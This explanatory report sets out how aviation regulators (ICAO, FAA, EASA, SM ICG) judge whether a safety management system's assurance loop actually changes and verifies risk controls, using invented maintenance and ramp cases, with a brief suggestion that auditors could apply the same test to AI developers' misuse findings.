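# How Aviation Regulators Judge Whether a Safety Assurance Loop Works, and How an Auditor Could Apply the Test to AI Misuse Findings

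## What a safety assurance loop is and what a regulator has to judge

A safety management system (SMS) is an organisation's formal arrangements for finding hazards, controlling risks and checking that the controls work. International standards and national laws require airlines, aircraft manufacturers, airports and air traffic services to have one. The assurance loop is the cycle within an SMS in which the organisation finds a weakness through monitoring, changes a risk control in response, and checks the change through further monitoring. Aviation regulators have to judge whether this loop works in a given company, which is harder than checking that the company has a safety manual.

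The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes the four components of an SMS for airlines and other operators in *Safety Management Systems for Aviation Service Providers* (2024). An organisation uses its safety policy to set objectives and assign responsibilities. Safety risk management (SRM) is the design work, in which people study how an operation runs, identify what could go wrong, decide how much risk is acceptable and build in risk controls (measures that reduce a risk). Safety assurance is the monitoring managers use to check whether staff follow those controls and whether the controls have the intended effect. Safety promotion covers training and communication. The assurance loop runs between safety assurance and SRM.

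### Who writes the rules, and which editions apply

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency with 193 member States, sets the worldwide requirements in Annex 19 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation. Annex 19 divides the four components into twelve elements and requires each provider to have a way to validate that its risk controls are effective. ICAO's *Safety Management* explains that since 1999 ICAO has audited its member States on their ability to oversee safety. The States oversee the companies, and ICAO does not inspect airlines itself.

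In the United States, the FAA writes the SMS rule and inspects for compliance with it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) drafts common European rules and publishes assessment tools that national authorities can use. The Safety Management International Collaboration Group (SM ICG) is a group of aviation authorities that writes shared guidance on safety management. It cannot make rules, so its guidance applies only where an authority chooses to use it.

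The text of Annex 19 that applies in December 2026 includes Amendment 2, which the ICAO Council adopted on 23 June 2025 and made applicable from 26 November 2026, according to ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025). Dandy Booksellers' entry for *Annex 19* lists the November 2025 printing as the third edition. The amendment extends SMS requirements to certified heliports and to international operators of remotely piloted aircraft. ICAO used to recommend that States periodically review the safety performance of individual providers. Standard 3.4.1.3 now requires States to assess providers' SMSs periodically and to monitor their safety performance, a change that ICAO's *Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2026) marks as an upgrade. A State must notify ICAO if it departs from a Standard, but not if it departs from a recommendation. Implementation will lag behind the applicability date. ICAO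 expected States and providers to need one to two years for most of the SMS changes, and two to five for those on measuring safety performance.

ICAO's *Safety Management Manual (Doc 9859)* explains how to apply the Annex. Its fourth edition dates from 2018, and a fifth is due to accompany Amendment 2. In spring 2026, Andrew Belshaw, who represents air traffic controllers on the ICAO panel concerned, wrote in *Report of the ICAO Safety Management Panel (SMP)* (2026) that publication had slipped to the first half of the year and that work was under way to have the manual available before November. ICAO's website still listed the fourth edition in July, and the fifth was not among the new publications in ICAO's August *Products and Services Catalogue* (2026). The fourth is therefore the latest edition that ICAO's public listings confirm, and anyone relying on the manual in December 2026 should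 check whether the fifth has replaced it. ICAO's *Safety Intelligence Manual (Doc 10159)* already replaces and expands the fourth edition's material on collecting and analysing safety data.

### The loop in US law

The FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2025), better known as 14 CFR Part 5, lays out the loop section by section. The rule has covered airlines since 2015. A 2024 amendment extended it to charter, commuter and commercial air tour operators and to the main aircraft manufacturers. Those already in business have until 28 May 2027 to comply.

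The loop starts with collecting data. Under § 5.71 an organisation must monitor its operations and their surroundings, audit its processes, evaluate the SMS, and investigate incidents and reports of possible non-compliance. It must also follow up hazard notices from outside and give employees a confidential way to report concerns without fear of reprisal. The same section requires the organisation to analyse the data it collects.

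The organisation next assesses its safety performance against its own safety objectives, as § 5.73 requires. The accountable executive, who has final authority over the operation and its budget, must take part in the review. The assessors must determine whether staff comply with the risk controls, how well the SMS performs, which controls are ineffective and whether new hazards have appeared. The FAA warns in its handbook for inspectors, *Safety Management System* (2026), that objectives such as zero accidents have limited value for managing safety. A maintenance department can meet that objective for years while one of its controls fails every week, so meeting it doesn't show managers that the controls work.

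The organisation's next step depends on what the assessors found. Section 5.75 obliges it to correct deficiencies in its safety performance. If the assessors found an ineffective control or a new hazard, the organisation must return the matter to SRM under § 5.73(b). Section 5.51 lists such a finding as one of four occasions for SRM, alongside new systems, changes to existing systems and new operational procedures. Section 5.73(b) does not list non-compliance alone. If staff skip a sound procedure, the organisation has to get them to follow it but does not need to redesign it.

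Once a matter is back in SRM, the organisation studies the system around the hazard, including its purpose, environment, procedures, people and equipment. It analyses the risk, decides whether that risk is acceptable and, if not, designs a control. Section 5.55(d) requires the organisation to evaluate, before introducing the control, whether the risk will be acceptable with it in place. The organisation then resumes monitoring, and the FAA handbook advises paying special attention to anything newly revised. The handbook says it is not surprising if a matter has to return to SRM again, because designers overlook things and conditions change.

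Section 5.97 requires an organisation to keep the outputs of risk management for as long as the control remains relevant, and the outputs of safety assurance for at least five years. With both sets of records, an inspector can start from a weakness found through monitoring and look for the decision that followed.

### Four outcomes of an assessment

An assessment can have four outcomes, according to the FAA's *Safety Management Oversight of Design and Production Approval Holders* (2025), an order for the staff who oversee manufacturers. An invented maintenance case shows how the outcomes differ.

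Mechanics at an airline top up engine oil overnight. If someone leaves the filler cap unlatched, oil can escape in flight. As a risk control, a second mechanic looks at every cap and signs the work card before the aircraft departs. The airline gathers data from audits of the cards, spot checks on the caps and pilots' reports of falling oil levels.

In the best case, the spot checks find every cap latched, the cards carry two genuine signatures and the oil reports stay within the airline's objective. Performance is then acceptable, and the loop has worked even though the airline changes nothing and just keeps monitoring.

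Now suppose the spot checks turn up loose caps, and the night shift has only one mechanic, who signs in both places. Nobody is following the control. The remedy is corrective action under § 5.75, which here means adding a second mechanic to the roster and perhaps some retraining, while leaving the check itself unchanged. The FAA order includes a lack of necessary resources among the causes of this outcome, so the mechanic is not necessarily at fault.

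If a second mechanic does look at every cap, caps may still come loose because a cap can sit flush with the engine while its latch is open. In that case retraining would achieve nothing, because the mechanics already follow the procedure and the control itself does not work. The airline has to return to SRM and redesign the control, for instance by having the second mechanic pull on the cap, or by fitting caps with a coloured band that shows when the latch is open.

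Monitoring can also reveal a hazard that the control was not designed to address. Suppose the airline buys new oil dispensers and a mechanic reports flecks of plastic from the nozzle in the oil, though every cap is latched. Because this hazard is new, the airline starts risk management again with an analysis of how the servicing job now works. Under § 5.57, it must also notify any outside party that contributes to the safety of its services and could address the hazard, which might include the dispenser supplier.

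The mistake most likely to keep a loop from working is to assume that staff aren't following a control when the control itself doesn't work. A manager who hears of another loose cap will naturally remind the mechanics to check properly, then close the case. The next cap comes loose after a mechanic has checked it exactly as instructed. The opposite mistake is to add a new control when staff already skip the existing one, since they can skip both. A regulator therefore has to check whether the organization diagnosed the problem correctly, as well as how it responded.

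### Why counting reports and closed cases is not enough

Most organisations can easily count the reports they received and the cases they closed, but those counts don't show whether the organisation diagnosed a problem correctly or changed a control.

Both a rise and a fall in reports are ambiguous. A rise, for example, can mean that more is going wrong or that employees have come to trust the reporting system. The FAA handbook counts readiness to report among the marks of a good safety culture.

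Closure figures have a different weakness, which is that they don't measure whether anyone fixed the underlying problem. Suppose two maintenance organisations each log forty reports in a year and close all forty. One closes every case with a reminder to staff. The other notices that six reports point to the same flaw in the latch check, and redesigns the check. Both have a closure rate of 100 per cent. Counting changed controls would be slightly better, but some cases rightly end with no change, and managers who knew the regulator was counting could alter controls that had nothing wrong with them.

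A count of employee reports is useful only as a prompt for a closer look. An organisation with no reports has lost one of the main sources of data for its loop, and an inspector would want to know why. The FAA's practice reflects this limited use of counts. Manufacturers covered by § 5.71(c) must send the agency a summary of confidential employee reports every six months. Under the FAA order, the inspector picks one or more reports from the summary and finds out what each revealed and what the company did about it.

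### Compliance-based and performance-based oversight

Following single cases in this way is part of a wider shift from compliance-based oversight, in which inspectors check whether an organisation follows the rules, to performance-based oversight, in which they judge what its arrangements achieve. At the airline with the oil caps, an inspector checking compliance would confirm that the procedure for the second check exists and that the cards are signed. An inspector judging performance would ask whether caps still come loose, how the airline would find out, and what it did the last time it found a loose one.

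Part 5 is a performance-based rule. The FAA handbook explains this with a comparison from navigation, where a regulator can either tell pilots exactly which equipment to use or set a standard for how accurate their navigation must be and let them choose the equipment. Under Part 5, a small charter company can comply with a much simpler SMS than a large airline's, but the FAA guidance for operators makes clear that it cannot drop any section of the rule.

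The FAA uses both kinds of oversight on manufacturers. Its staff audit companies against Part 5, and failing an audit can lead to enforcement. They also carry out a yearly maturity assessment, which grades each SMS component as present, suitable, operating or effective. The FAA does not intend this assessment as a compliance check. A company that falls short of "effective" receives feedback and encouragement to improve, and the agency uses the results to guide its oversight for the following year.

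The two approaches overlap, because § 5.73 legally requires organisations to evaluate whether their risk controls are effective. An airline that never does so has broken the rule, but one that conscientiously evaluates its latch check and reaches the wrong conclusion may well have complied. Only an inspector who looks at results will notice that its caps still come loose. Good performance doesn't excuse a breach either, because the FAA handbook forbids organisations to substitute their own SMS decisions for compliance with other regulations.

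A drawback of performance-based oversight is that it relies on judgement. Two inspectors will nearly always agree on whether a work card has two signatures, but they may not agree on whether an airline drew the right lesson from six loose caps. Under the FAA order, inspectors should ask open-ended questions, weigh the facts of each case and consult colleagues. Regulators have also built structured assessment tools to make such judgements more consistent.

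Companies that develop AI models face a similar problem with misuse findings, which are their recorded conclusions that someone used or tried to use a model to cause harm. A developer can log a finding, ban the user and close the case without changing any risk control. How could an auditor tell whether the finding changed a control, and whether the changed control works?

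## What present, suitable, operating and effective mean

Aviation regulators grade the parts of a safety management system on a scale of four grades: present, suitable, operating and effective. SM ICG, whose members include the FAA, EASA and the UK Civil Aviation Authority (UK CAA), defines these grades in its *Safety Management System (SMS) Evaluation Tool* (2019). The tool divides an SMS into numbered items called indicators, and an evaluator grades each one separately. An airline's reporting system can therefore be graded effective even if its process for checking risk controls exists only on paper.

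### The four grades and the evidence for each

An indicator is *present* if the organisation has written it into its SMS documentation, which an evaluator can usually check by reading. At the airline with the oil caps, the evaluator would look for a written process for finding out whether the second mechanic's check works.

It is *suitable* if it fits the organisation's size, nature and complexity and the risk inherent in its activity. The evidence is still mostly documents, but the evaluator has to compare them with what the organisation does. Ten spot checks a year at head office might suit an airline with three aircraft but would not suit one with sixty aircraft and four maintenance bases. SM ICG accepts that a desktop review can cover much of the work on these two grades, though a visit gives the inspector a chance to advise the organisation.

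An *operating* indicator is in use and producing an output. To confirm this, the evaluator needs records and will probably also need to talk to staff. For the spot checks, the evaluator would look at completed check sheets and talk to the mechanics who filled them in. A folder of results counts as an output even if nobody has acted on them.

An *effective* indicator achieves the desired outcome and has a positive safety impact, so evidence of activity is no longer enough. When an organisation checks its risk controls, SM ICG expects it to act on what it learns so that the controls work. The airline would have to show that its spot checks led it to correct the latch check and that fewer caps then came loose.

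"Positive safety impact" is a claim about cause, so this grade is much harder to establish than the others. Loose caps may become rarer because the airline redesigned the check, or because it retired the engine type with the awkward latch. SM ICG requires evaluators to record the evidence but lets them judge how to weigh such explanations.

### The ordering rule

Under SM ICG's rule, an evaluator can grade an item as present only if it is documented, and as operating or effective only if it is present. SM ICG requires documentation because it makes results consistent and repeatable. Suppose a night-shift supervisor pulls on every oil cap out of habit and regularly catches loose ones. The evaluator cannot grade this check as effective even though it works, and the airline will lose it when the supervisor retires. Writing the check into the procedure would solve both problems.

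The rule is hardest on small organisations, where people often manage safety by talking to each other. The FAA handbook for inspectors is more lenient in that its definition of a procedure includes unwritten methods, but Part 5 still requires organisations to document the SMS itself. EASA's *Management System Assessment Tool* (MSAT, 2023) allows very small organisations to keep records of safety discussions to a minimum if staff prefer to communicate verbally, but the rule still applies to them.

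SM ICG's wording makes "operating" depend on "present" but does not mention "suitable". On a literal reading, a documented process that staff use could count as operating even if it no longer fits the organisation. EASA fixed this in the first edition of its *Management System Assessment Tool* (2017), which requires an item to be present and then confirmed as suitable before it can be operating and perhaps effective. The FAA order on manufacturers defines the terms in the same sequence, so only a suitable SMS can be operating and only an operating one can be effective.

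### Why evaluators must judge suitability again

A process can stop being suitable even if it doesn't change. Suppose the airline doubles its fleet and hires contractors to service aircraft overnight at three more airports. Its staff still do the monthly spot checks at the home base and keep perfect records, but most of the caps are now opened and closed at airports the airline never checks. An evaluator who reused the old "suitable" grade would miss this problem.

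SM ICG therefore advises evaluators to reconsider suitability at every later evaluation, taking into account any changes to the organisation and its activities. After a significant change, the authority may need to review the whole evaluation. EASA also recommends considering again, at the end of a full assessment, whether the whole system matches the organisation's size and the complexity of its work.

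Headcount is a poor guide to whether a system is suitable. EASA points out that some small organisations do safety-critical work that depends on many outside parties. Small organisations are also more easily disrupted when one person retires or falls ill, while a large organisation may struggle more with rapid growth. EASA makes the organisation responsible for showing that its system is suitable, and the authority then judges whether it has done so.

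### How the scale developed

SM ICG already used the four grades in the first version of its *Safety Management System Evaluation Tool* (2012), which it designed for regulators to adapt. In that version, an effective indicator had to achieve the desired outcome. By 2017, EASA's tool explicitly required a positive safety impact, and by 2019 SM ICG's did too.

The scale's origins before 2012 are less clear. The UK CAA still offers its previous "Phase 1" evaluation frameworks to organisations looking for gaps in an SMS. An undated CAA gap analysis form has columns for whether an item is in place and whether the organisation has documented it, but no separate column for whether it is effective. This is a simpler way to assess an SMS, but there is no firm evidence that SM ICG based its scale on the form.

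Later tools added levels at either end. In the UK CAA's *CAA SMS Evaluation Tool*, an element of the SMS is "initiating" if some of its items are not yet present and suitable. To reach "excellence", it must show signs of best practice beyond effectiveness. SM ICG includes both levels as options in a 2019 sample summary, where "excellence" describes an industry leader that shares its best practices. The *Safety Management System Evaluation Tool* from New Zealand's Civil Aviation Authority has a fifth level, "best practice", but the authority does not require organisations to reach it for certification.

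The extra levels give an organisation something to aim for once it is effective. The safety consultant Mario Pierobon makes a similar case for SMART, a five-level maturity scale developed by researchers at the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre and elsewhere. He writes in *SMS* (2026) that the scale's top two levels go beyond what EASA counts as effective.

The treatment of "suitable" has changed the most. In 2017 EASA described "present", "operating" and "effective" for each item but not "suitable", arguing that suitability was specific to each organisation and impossible to define for all of them. SM ICG provided descriptions of "suitable" in 2019. For checking risk controls, for example, it expects the organisation to have defined responsibilities, methods and timelines, and to have included its contractors. EASA added its own descriptions in 2023 but still maintained that no definition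 could fit every organisation.

Descriptions probably help evaluators agree, but they can also narrow what evaluators consider. An airline could define clear responsibilities and timelines, which are signs of a well-written procedure, and still plan far too few spot checks for its fleet, so an evaluator also needs to keep the general definition in mind.

### The FAA's two versions

The FAA uses the same four words in two different ways. In its yearly maturity assessment of manufacturers, FAA staff grade whole SMS components instead of single indicators. "Operating" means the SMS functions across the organisation as the company has described. To be "effective", an operating SMS must have demonstrated continued improvement that shows in the organisation's safety performance.

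A manufacturer could meet either this definition or SM ICG's without meeting the other. One that has cut its failures to a very low rate and kept them there has achieved the desired outcome, but may struggle to show continued improvement. One with a poor record could show steady improvement long before its results were good enough.

The other version comes from Flight Standards, the part of the FAA that oversees airlines and other operators. Its maturity model runs from M1 to M4, and the FAA summarises it in *Understanding the Relationship Between Safety Culture & SMS Maturity* (2026). The levels describe stages of growth and take account of how employees behave:

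- **M1, present:** The SMS is heavy on policy and reactive. Employees resist it, and problems typically come to light from outside.
- **M2, suitable:** The organisation is at an early stage. Employees are starting to report, and managers make basic use of safety assurance data.
- **M3, operating:** The SMS is integrated and functioning. The organisation carries out SRM when something triggers it, and puts safety ahead of production.
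- **M4, effective:** The organisation manages risk proactively, and employees drive improvement.

SM ICG uses "suitable" to describe how well a process fits the organisation, even if the process has never been used, whereas Flight Standards uses it to describe early and partial use.

The oil cap example shows how much the grades can differ between sets of definitions. Suppose the airline has three bases and a well-designed plan for spot checks, which it puts into practice over several years. The table gives the grade that each set most naturally supports.

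| Stage | SM ICG tool | FAA order on manufacturers | FAA M1 to M4 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan fits the airline, but spot checks have not begun | Suitable | Suitable | M1, present |
| Staff carry out spot checks at one base and do a basic analysis | Operating | Suitable | M2, suitable |
| Staff check all three bases; loose caps fell in the first year and have stayed within the objective since | Effective | Operating | M3, operating |

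At the middle stage, the airline is "operating" by SM ICG's definition because the spot checks are in use and produce results, but only "suitable" under the FAA order because the checks do not yet function across the organisation. At the last stage, the lack of further improvement counts against the airline under the order. A strict SM ICG evaluator might dispute the middle-stage grade, and a real FAA rating would cover much more than one process.

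The FAA would not use its order on manufacturers to rate an airline, but a manufacturer that also runs a repair station can have a single SMS that both parts of the agency oversee. To interpret a grade, the reader therefore needs to know which definitions the evaluator used.

### What follows from a grade

SM ICG advises authorities not to approve an organisation unless all its SMS processes are present and suitable. Once the SMS is running and any transition period has ended, the evaluator should issue a finding for any process that is not operating. A finding is a formal failure that the organisation must correct. If a process is operating but not effective, SM ICG advises against a finding, but the evaluator may make an observation, which is a suggested improvement.

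An assurance loop can therefore run for years without results and still not receive a finding. For example, the airline's spot checks might find loose caps every year. Each time, managers send the problem back to SRM, analyse the risk and add another signature to the work card, but caps keep coming loose at the same rate. Because every process is in use and producing an output, the evaluator can make only an observation.

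One good reason for this leniency is that inspectors can issue findings only against rules, as EASA notes, and EASA's assessment tool is not legally binding. Another is that companies may resent formal action based on an inspector's judgement. When FAA officials discussed SMS maturity at an industry summit in April 2026, attendees worried that local inspectors would approve SMSs inconsistently, according to AIN's *FAA Eyes Collaboration Toward Enhancing SMS* (2026).

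SM ICG recognised in 2012 that most organisations need several years to develop an effective SMS. A regulator that penalised every young SMS for weak results would issue many findings and learn little from them.

The best argument for recording poor results as observations rather than findings is that findings would discourage candour. Most of the evidence that a control is failing comes from the organisation's own monitoring. If poor results led to findings, a safety manager would have a reason to carry out fewer spot checks or set an easier objective. An observation lets the inspector raise the problem without punishing the organisation for finding it.

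EASA also rewards better performance by letting an authority extend the interval between its oversight cycles if all of an organisation's processes are operating and certain key ones are effective. The key processes are hazard identification, risk assessment and mitigation, management of change, and compliance monitoring. Safety performance monitoring, through which an organisation checks whether its controls work, only has to be operating. But an organisation with failing controls would find it hard to defend an "effective" grade for risk mitigation.

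The argument against leniency is that an SMS is meant to reduce risk. Under SM ICG's guidance, an airline that runs no spot checks gets a finding, while one whose spot checks achieve nothing gets advice, even though its passengers may be no safer. An organisation that understands this can concentrate on producing records rather than reducing risk.

Slides from the UK CAA equate present and suitable with compliance, and operating and effective with performance. They also offer an alternative reading, based on a rule for organisations that manage aircraft airworthiness, in which an SMS must be effective to be compliant. Under that reading, an inspector could issue a finding against an ineffective SMS.

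In 2012 SM ICG recommended a higher expectation for ongoing surveillance, that every indicator should be at least operating and every element of the SMS should be effective. CAA NZ still looks for overall effectiveness when it assesses an SMS's maturity.

EASA's 2017 edition ruled out findings for any process that was operating but not effective. The 2023 edition partly reversed this by allowing a finding where an organisation repeatedly and structurally ignores signs that its system is ineffective, or takes no action to make it more effective. EASA also allows a finding where an organisation has not properly addressed a serious risk.

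This is a sensible place to draw the line, because an organisation can report bad results without fear as long as it responds to them. But deciding what counts as a response is difficult. The airline that adds a signature every year has taken action each time. To issue a finding, an inspector would have to argue that repeating a failed remedy amounts to ignoring the evidence, or that the remaining risk is serious enough to justify a finding by itself.

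### Why SM ICG advises against scores

SM ICG recommends against turning the grades into numbers, though authorities that oversee hundreds of organisations may want to. The tool is meant to help evaluators judge maturity consistently, and SM ICG warns that scores may encourage behaviour that undermines a positive safety culture. A manager with a target score, for instance, has a reason to argue about grades instead of fixing controls.

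If authorities decide to use scores anyway, SM ICG advises giving "effective" disproportionately more points than the lower grades, to encourage organisations to go beyond "operating". It says authorities should use the scores to compare organisations and help them improve, but should not set a pass mark. EASA gives similar advice and adds that a high score does not guarantee future performance, since new risks can make earlier assessments obsolete.

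The four grades are ordinal, meaning that they have an order but no fixed distance between them. Nobody has shown that the step from present to suitable is worth as much as the step from operating to effective. An average, even a weighted one, treats the grades as quantities. It also lets strength in one place offset weakness in another, but in an assurance loop, good reporting cannot make up for a failure to change controls.

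Suppose an authority grades two airlines on collecting reports, analysing data, auditing procedures, training staff and redesigning controls. Airline A is rated operating on all five. Airline B is rated effective on the first four and has a suitable procedure for redesigning controls, but has never used it.

If the four grades are scored 1, 2, 3 and 4, Airline A averages 3.0 and Airline B averages (4 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 2) ÷ 5 = 3.6. Airline B scores higher even though its loop is broken and only it should receive a finding.

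Weighted scores make the comparison worse. If each grade is worth twice the one below, the scores are 1, 2, 4 and 8. Airline A then averages 4.0 and Airline B averages (8 + 8 + 8 + 8 + 2) ÷ 5 = 6.8. The extra credit for being effective, which SM ICG intended as an incentive, makes the broken link even harder to see in Airline B's average.

A careful evaluator might reduce the damage by marking Airline B down elsewhere. For example, SM ICG's description of an effective reporting system includes acting on reports in good time. But an authority should not have to rely on evaluators to make that adjustment.

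The UK CAA grades each element of the SMS by its weakest item. An element counts as "operating" only if every item in it is at least operating, and the UK CAA requires every element to be operating for continued approval. If the five activities formed one element, Airline A would be "operating" and Airline B would be "present and suitable". This method suits a loop in which each step depends on the others.

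However, the UK CAA can award "effectiveness achieved" without every item being effective. It requires each item to be at least operating, then judges the element as a whole. If Airline B began using its redesign procedure but never produced a control that worked, the element could still receive that grade because of the other four activities. An authority that wants to find which activity is failing has to check the grades for individual items and the evidence behind them.

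## How the SM ICG and EASA tools question the loop

To find the failing part of a safety management system, an evaluator using SM ICG's 2019 tool works through 24 one-page sheets with 47 indicators. Ten of those indicators cover most of the assurance loop. Most of the others deal with matters such as safety policy, training and emergency planning.

### The layout of a sheet

The top half of a sheet is a form with one row per indicator. Indicator 2.1.2, for instance, is that the organisation verifies or audits its risk controls to confirm that they work. Its row has four boxes for the grades, a column headed "How it is achieved" and a column for comments. At the airline with the oil caps, the evaluator might write under "How it is achieved" that supervisors spot-check caps at all three bases every month. In the comments, the evaluator could write that the check sheets for March to August showed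 eleven loose caps and that the airline redesigned the latch check in September.

The bottom half of the sheet contains guidance, with a list of prompts headed "What to look for" followed by a short description of each grade. SM ICG tells evaluators that the prompts are reminders, not a checklist, and it does not tie any prompt to a particular grade. An evaluator can therefore award a grade without following every prompt.

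Indicators on the same sheet share one set of grade descriptions. For example, the evaluator grades data analysis (1.1.6) and safety investigations (1.1.7) separately but reads the same four descriptions for both, and has to decide which sentences apply to each indicator.

Annex 19 starts with safety policy, but the tool starts with SRM because SM ICG considers it the most important component and wants evaluators to give it the most attention. Evaluators with a specific concern may take the sheets in another order. An organisation can also use the tool to grade itself and present the result to its authority.

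### How evaluators gather evidence

SM ICG's *Safety Oversight Following the Implementation of Safety Management Systems (SMS)* (2022) is guidance for authorities overseeing organisations that already run an SMS. It advises evaluators to prepare by reading the organisation's manuals, earlier findings and corrective actions. It also advises them to review the organisation's safety performance results and, if possible, compare them with those of similar organisations.

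Documents and records are the easiest evidence to obtain, since the organisation can send them in advance. At the airline, they would show that someone rewrote the latch check, but not whether the night shift uses the new version. The evaluator can find that out by interviewing the mechanics, either with prepared questions (a structured interview) or by having a mechanic describe the last loose cap in their own words, prompted by open questions (free recall). Free recall is probably better for learning what happened after a report, because a prepared question can give away the expected answer.

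Evaluators can also watch a shift to see whether mechanics do the new check when several aircraft need servicing at once, although people tend to be more careful in front of an inspector. If the airline changed the equipment, a physical inspection is better evidence. The evaluator can see whether the caps have the coloured bands the airline said it fitted.

The most direct method is testing, such as leaving a cap unlatched on a parked aircraft to see whether the second mechanic finds it. This can disrupt the organisation's work, so SM ICG suggests that evaluators attend the organisation's own routine tests as guests.

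The authority should record how many items the evaluators sampled and how well the sample represented the organisation's sites, units and groups of staff, because thirty check sheets from the home base, for example, are weak evidence about contractors at three other airports.

### What separates operating from effective

The loop begins on a sheet with four indicators, which cover a process for identifying hazards from several sources (1.1.4), hazards related to human performance (1.1.5), analysis of safety data for trends (1.1.6) and investigations into why something happened (1.1.7). An organisation counts as "operating" if it identifies and documents hazards and records its investigations. To count as "effective", it must keep its hazard register up to date, search for hazards continuously and involve key staff and outside organisations. It must also act on the causes its investigations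 identify, which is the only requirement here that goes beyond finding and assessing hazards.

Indicator 1.2.3 covers decisions about risk controls. Unusually, its description of "operating" includes a result: the organisation must apply controls that reduce the risk to an acceptable level. An organisation whose controls leave the risk unacceptably high can therefore fall short of "operating", which would justify a finding. The organisation must also set deadlines and assign responsibilities. To be "effective", the controls must be practical, sustainable and timely, and must not create new risks. The prompts include checking whether the controls have reduced the remaining risk, and reviewing any that depend entirely on people, as the airline's latch check does.

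A safety performance indicator (SPI) is a measure, such as loose caps per thousand services, that an organisation tracks to see how well it is managing safety. Under 2.1.1, an organisation is operating if it monitors meaningful SPIs and analyses them for trends. It is effective if its SPIs provide reliable data that show how well its controls work, and if it acts when the data show that a control is ineffective. SM ICG points out that a bad trend may also mean that the organisation chose the wrong SPI. If the loose-cap rate rose only because supervisors had doubled their spot checks, the airline would need a better measure, not a new latch check.

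Indicator 2.1.2 comes closest to asking whether the loop works. An organisation is rated "operating" if it checks whether staff apply its controls and whether the controls are effective. It is rated "effective" if it also acts to make sure the controls are effective. An airline could check every control on schedule, find that half of them fail, and still be rated "operating".

One prompt under 2.1.2 addresses this gap: "Review where risk controls have been changed as a result of the assessment." To follow it, the evaluator needs an example of a changed control, the assessment that preceded it and some evidence that the assessment led to the change. No other prompt on the loop's sheets is specifically about controls that changed because of what monitoring found. An organisation without an example is not necessarily at fault, since its controls may all have worked, but its assessments should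 then show good results, which the evaluator can check.

Corrective action after audits has its own indicator, 2.1.7. An organisation is rated "operating" if it analyses the causes of audit findings and follows up corrective actions according to its procedures. It is rated "effective" if it investigates systemic causes and verifies that the corrective actions worked. Evaluators should look for repeat findings, which suggest that an earlier correction failed, and compare the organisation's own audit results with those of outside auditors. If outside auditors regularly find problems that internal auditors miss, the internal audits are a poor source of data for the loop.

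Management of change (2.2.1) applies when an organisation plans something new, which may include a new risk control. For the process to be operating, the organisation must assess the risks and put controls in place before it decides to go ahead. For the process to be effective, the organisation must do this for every change that may affect safety, consider the combined effect of several changes, and follow up to ensure that it made each change safely. Each change's controls must also achieve their planned effect.

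The last of the ten, 2.3.1, concerns the SMS's own processes. An organisation rates as "operating" if it periodically reviews whether its SMS is effective and takes appropriate action. To rate as "effective", it must draw on several sources of information, including its analysis of safety data, when it decides what to improve. The two grades are closer here than elsewhere because "operating" already requires action.

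### An operator that logs everything and changes nothing

In an invented example, a regional airline's ground staff use belt loaders, vehicles with a conveyor that lifts baggage into the hold. A loader that hits the fuselage can damage it. As a risk control, a colleague stands at a marked spot and guides the driver, who must stop at a painted line.

The airline receives about 300 safety reports a year and logs each one within two days. An analyst classifies them and plots the trends. Over three years, with no change in the number of flights, reports of loaders touching or nearly touching an aircraft rise from 12 to 19 and then 27. The airline's investigators find that the guide cannot see the loader's front corner from the marked spot. Checks on the ground confirm that staff follow the procedure but loaders still come too close.

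Every month the safety committee looks at the graph, notes it in the minutes and closes the new cases as "trend under monitoring". Nobody moves the marked spot or changes anything else about the control.

The rest of the SMS is in good order. Internal auditors found that some training certificates had expired, and the airline renewed them, corrected the cause and confirmed that the problem had not returned. Before introducing new rostering software, the airline made sure its existing limits on duty hours would still apply, and it checked afterwards that they did. Its annual review of the SMS led to a simpler reporting form.

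The table gives the grades two evaluators might award. The careful one applies the requirement that an effective item must have a positive safety impact, and checks evidence beyond the paperwork. The generous one relies on the sheet's descriptions and gives the airline the benefit of the doubt.

| Indicator | Careful evaluator | Generous evaluator | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1.4 Hazard identification | Operating | Effective | The register is thorough, but has not made the ramp safer |
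| 1.1.5 Human performance hazards | Operating | Effective | The airline recognised the guide's blind spot, but left it there |
| 1.1.6 Data analysis | Operating | Effective | The analyst spotted the trend, but nobody used the result |
| 1.1.7 Investigations | Operating | Operating | Nobody acted on the cause that the investigators found |
| 1.2.3 Risk controls | Suitable | Operating | The process has produced no new control; the generous evaluator counts the old one |
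| 2.1.1 SPIs | Operating | Operating | The trend revealed an ineffective control, and no action followed |
| 2.1.2 Verification of controls | Operating | Operating | The airline checks its controls but has no changed control to show |
| 2.1.7 Action after audits | Effective | Effective | The auditors' findings led to corrections that worked |
| 2.2.1 Management of change | Effective | Effective | The airline handled the new software well |
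| 2.3.1 Improvement of the SMS | Operating | Effective | The review improved the reporting form but missed the main weakness |

Even the generous evaluator cannot grade the airline effective on 1.1.7, 2.1.1 or 2.1.2, because the description of "effective" for each item requires action. But an item graded operating leads only to an observation, so this evaluator would give the airline six effective grades, four operating grades and no finding.

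The careful evaluator can issue a finding under 1.2.3, because the airline has not used its process for deciding on controls and the risk is still growing. To reach that finding, the evaluator must ask what the process produced in response to the reports. An evaluator who asks only whether the airline applies risk controls will see nothing wrong, because the belt loader procedure exists and staff follow it.

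The airline could also protect itself on paper if the committee wrote "risk accepted, existing controls sufficient" on each case, because the process would then have an output. The evaluator would then have to turn to 1.2.2, which covers the criteria for accepting risk, and challenge the decision itself by asking who had the authority to accept 27 incidents in a year and what the justification was. The sheet for 1.2.2 includes a prompt to check who may accept what level of risk.

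Two indicators do not capture the failure. Indicator 2.1.7 starts from an audit, so it does not cover the belt loader problem, which was found through staff reports and checks on the ground. Under the management of change indicator, an airline that never changes a control does not have to show that it can manage such a change, and it may earn a high grade for the few other changes it makes.

The sheet on the reporting system could even make the airline look better than it is. One of its prompts is to review closure rates, and this airline has closed every case. Its description of "effective" does require timely action on reports, but a hurried evaluator might count closing a case as acting on it.

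### Whether one indicator can follow a report to the end

A complete test of the loop would start with a single report and end with evidence that a changed control works, but none of the indicators covers that whole path.

The reporting indicators start from reports and require action on them, but they do not require anyone to check whether the action worked. The same is true of investigations under 1.1.7. Verification under 2.1.2 starts from a control, so an evaluator could grade it without opening a report. Its description of "effective" only implies that the organisation should recheck a control after changing it. Management of change covers follow-up well but does not require the organisation to show why it made the change.

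Corrective action under 2.1.7 comes closest, since it runs from a problem through its causes to a verified correction. But the problem has to come from an audit, and the correction does not have to involve a risk control. Renewing an expired certificate and checking a month later that it is still valid would satisfy 2.1.7.

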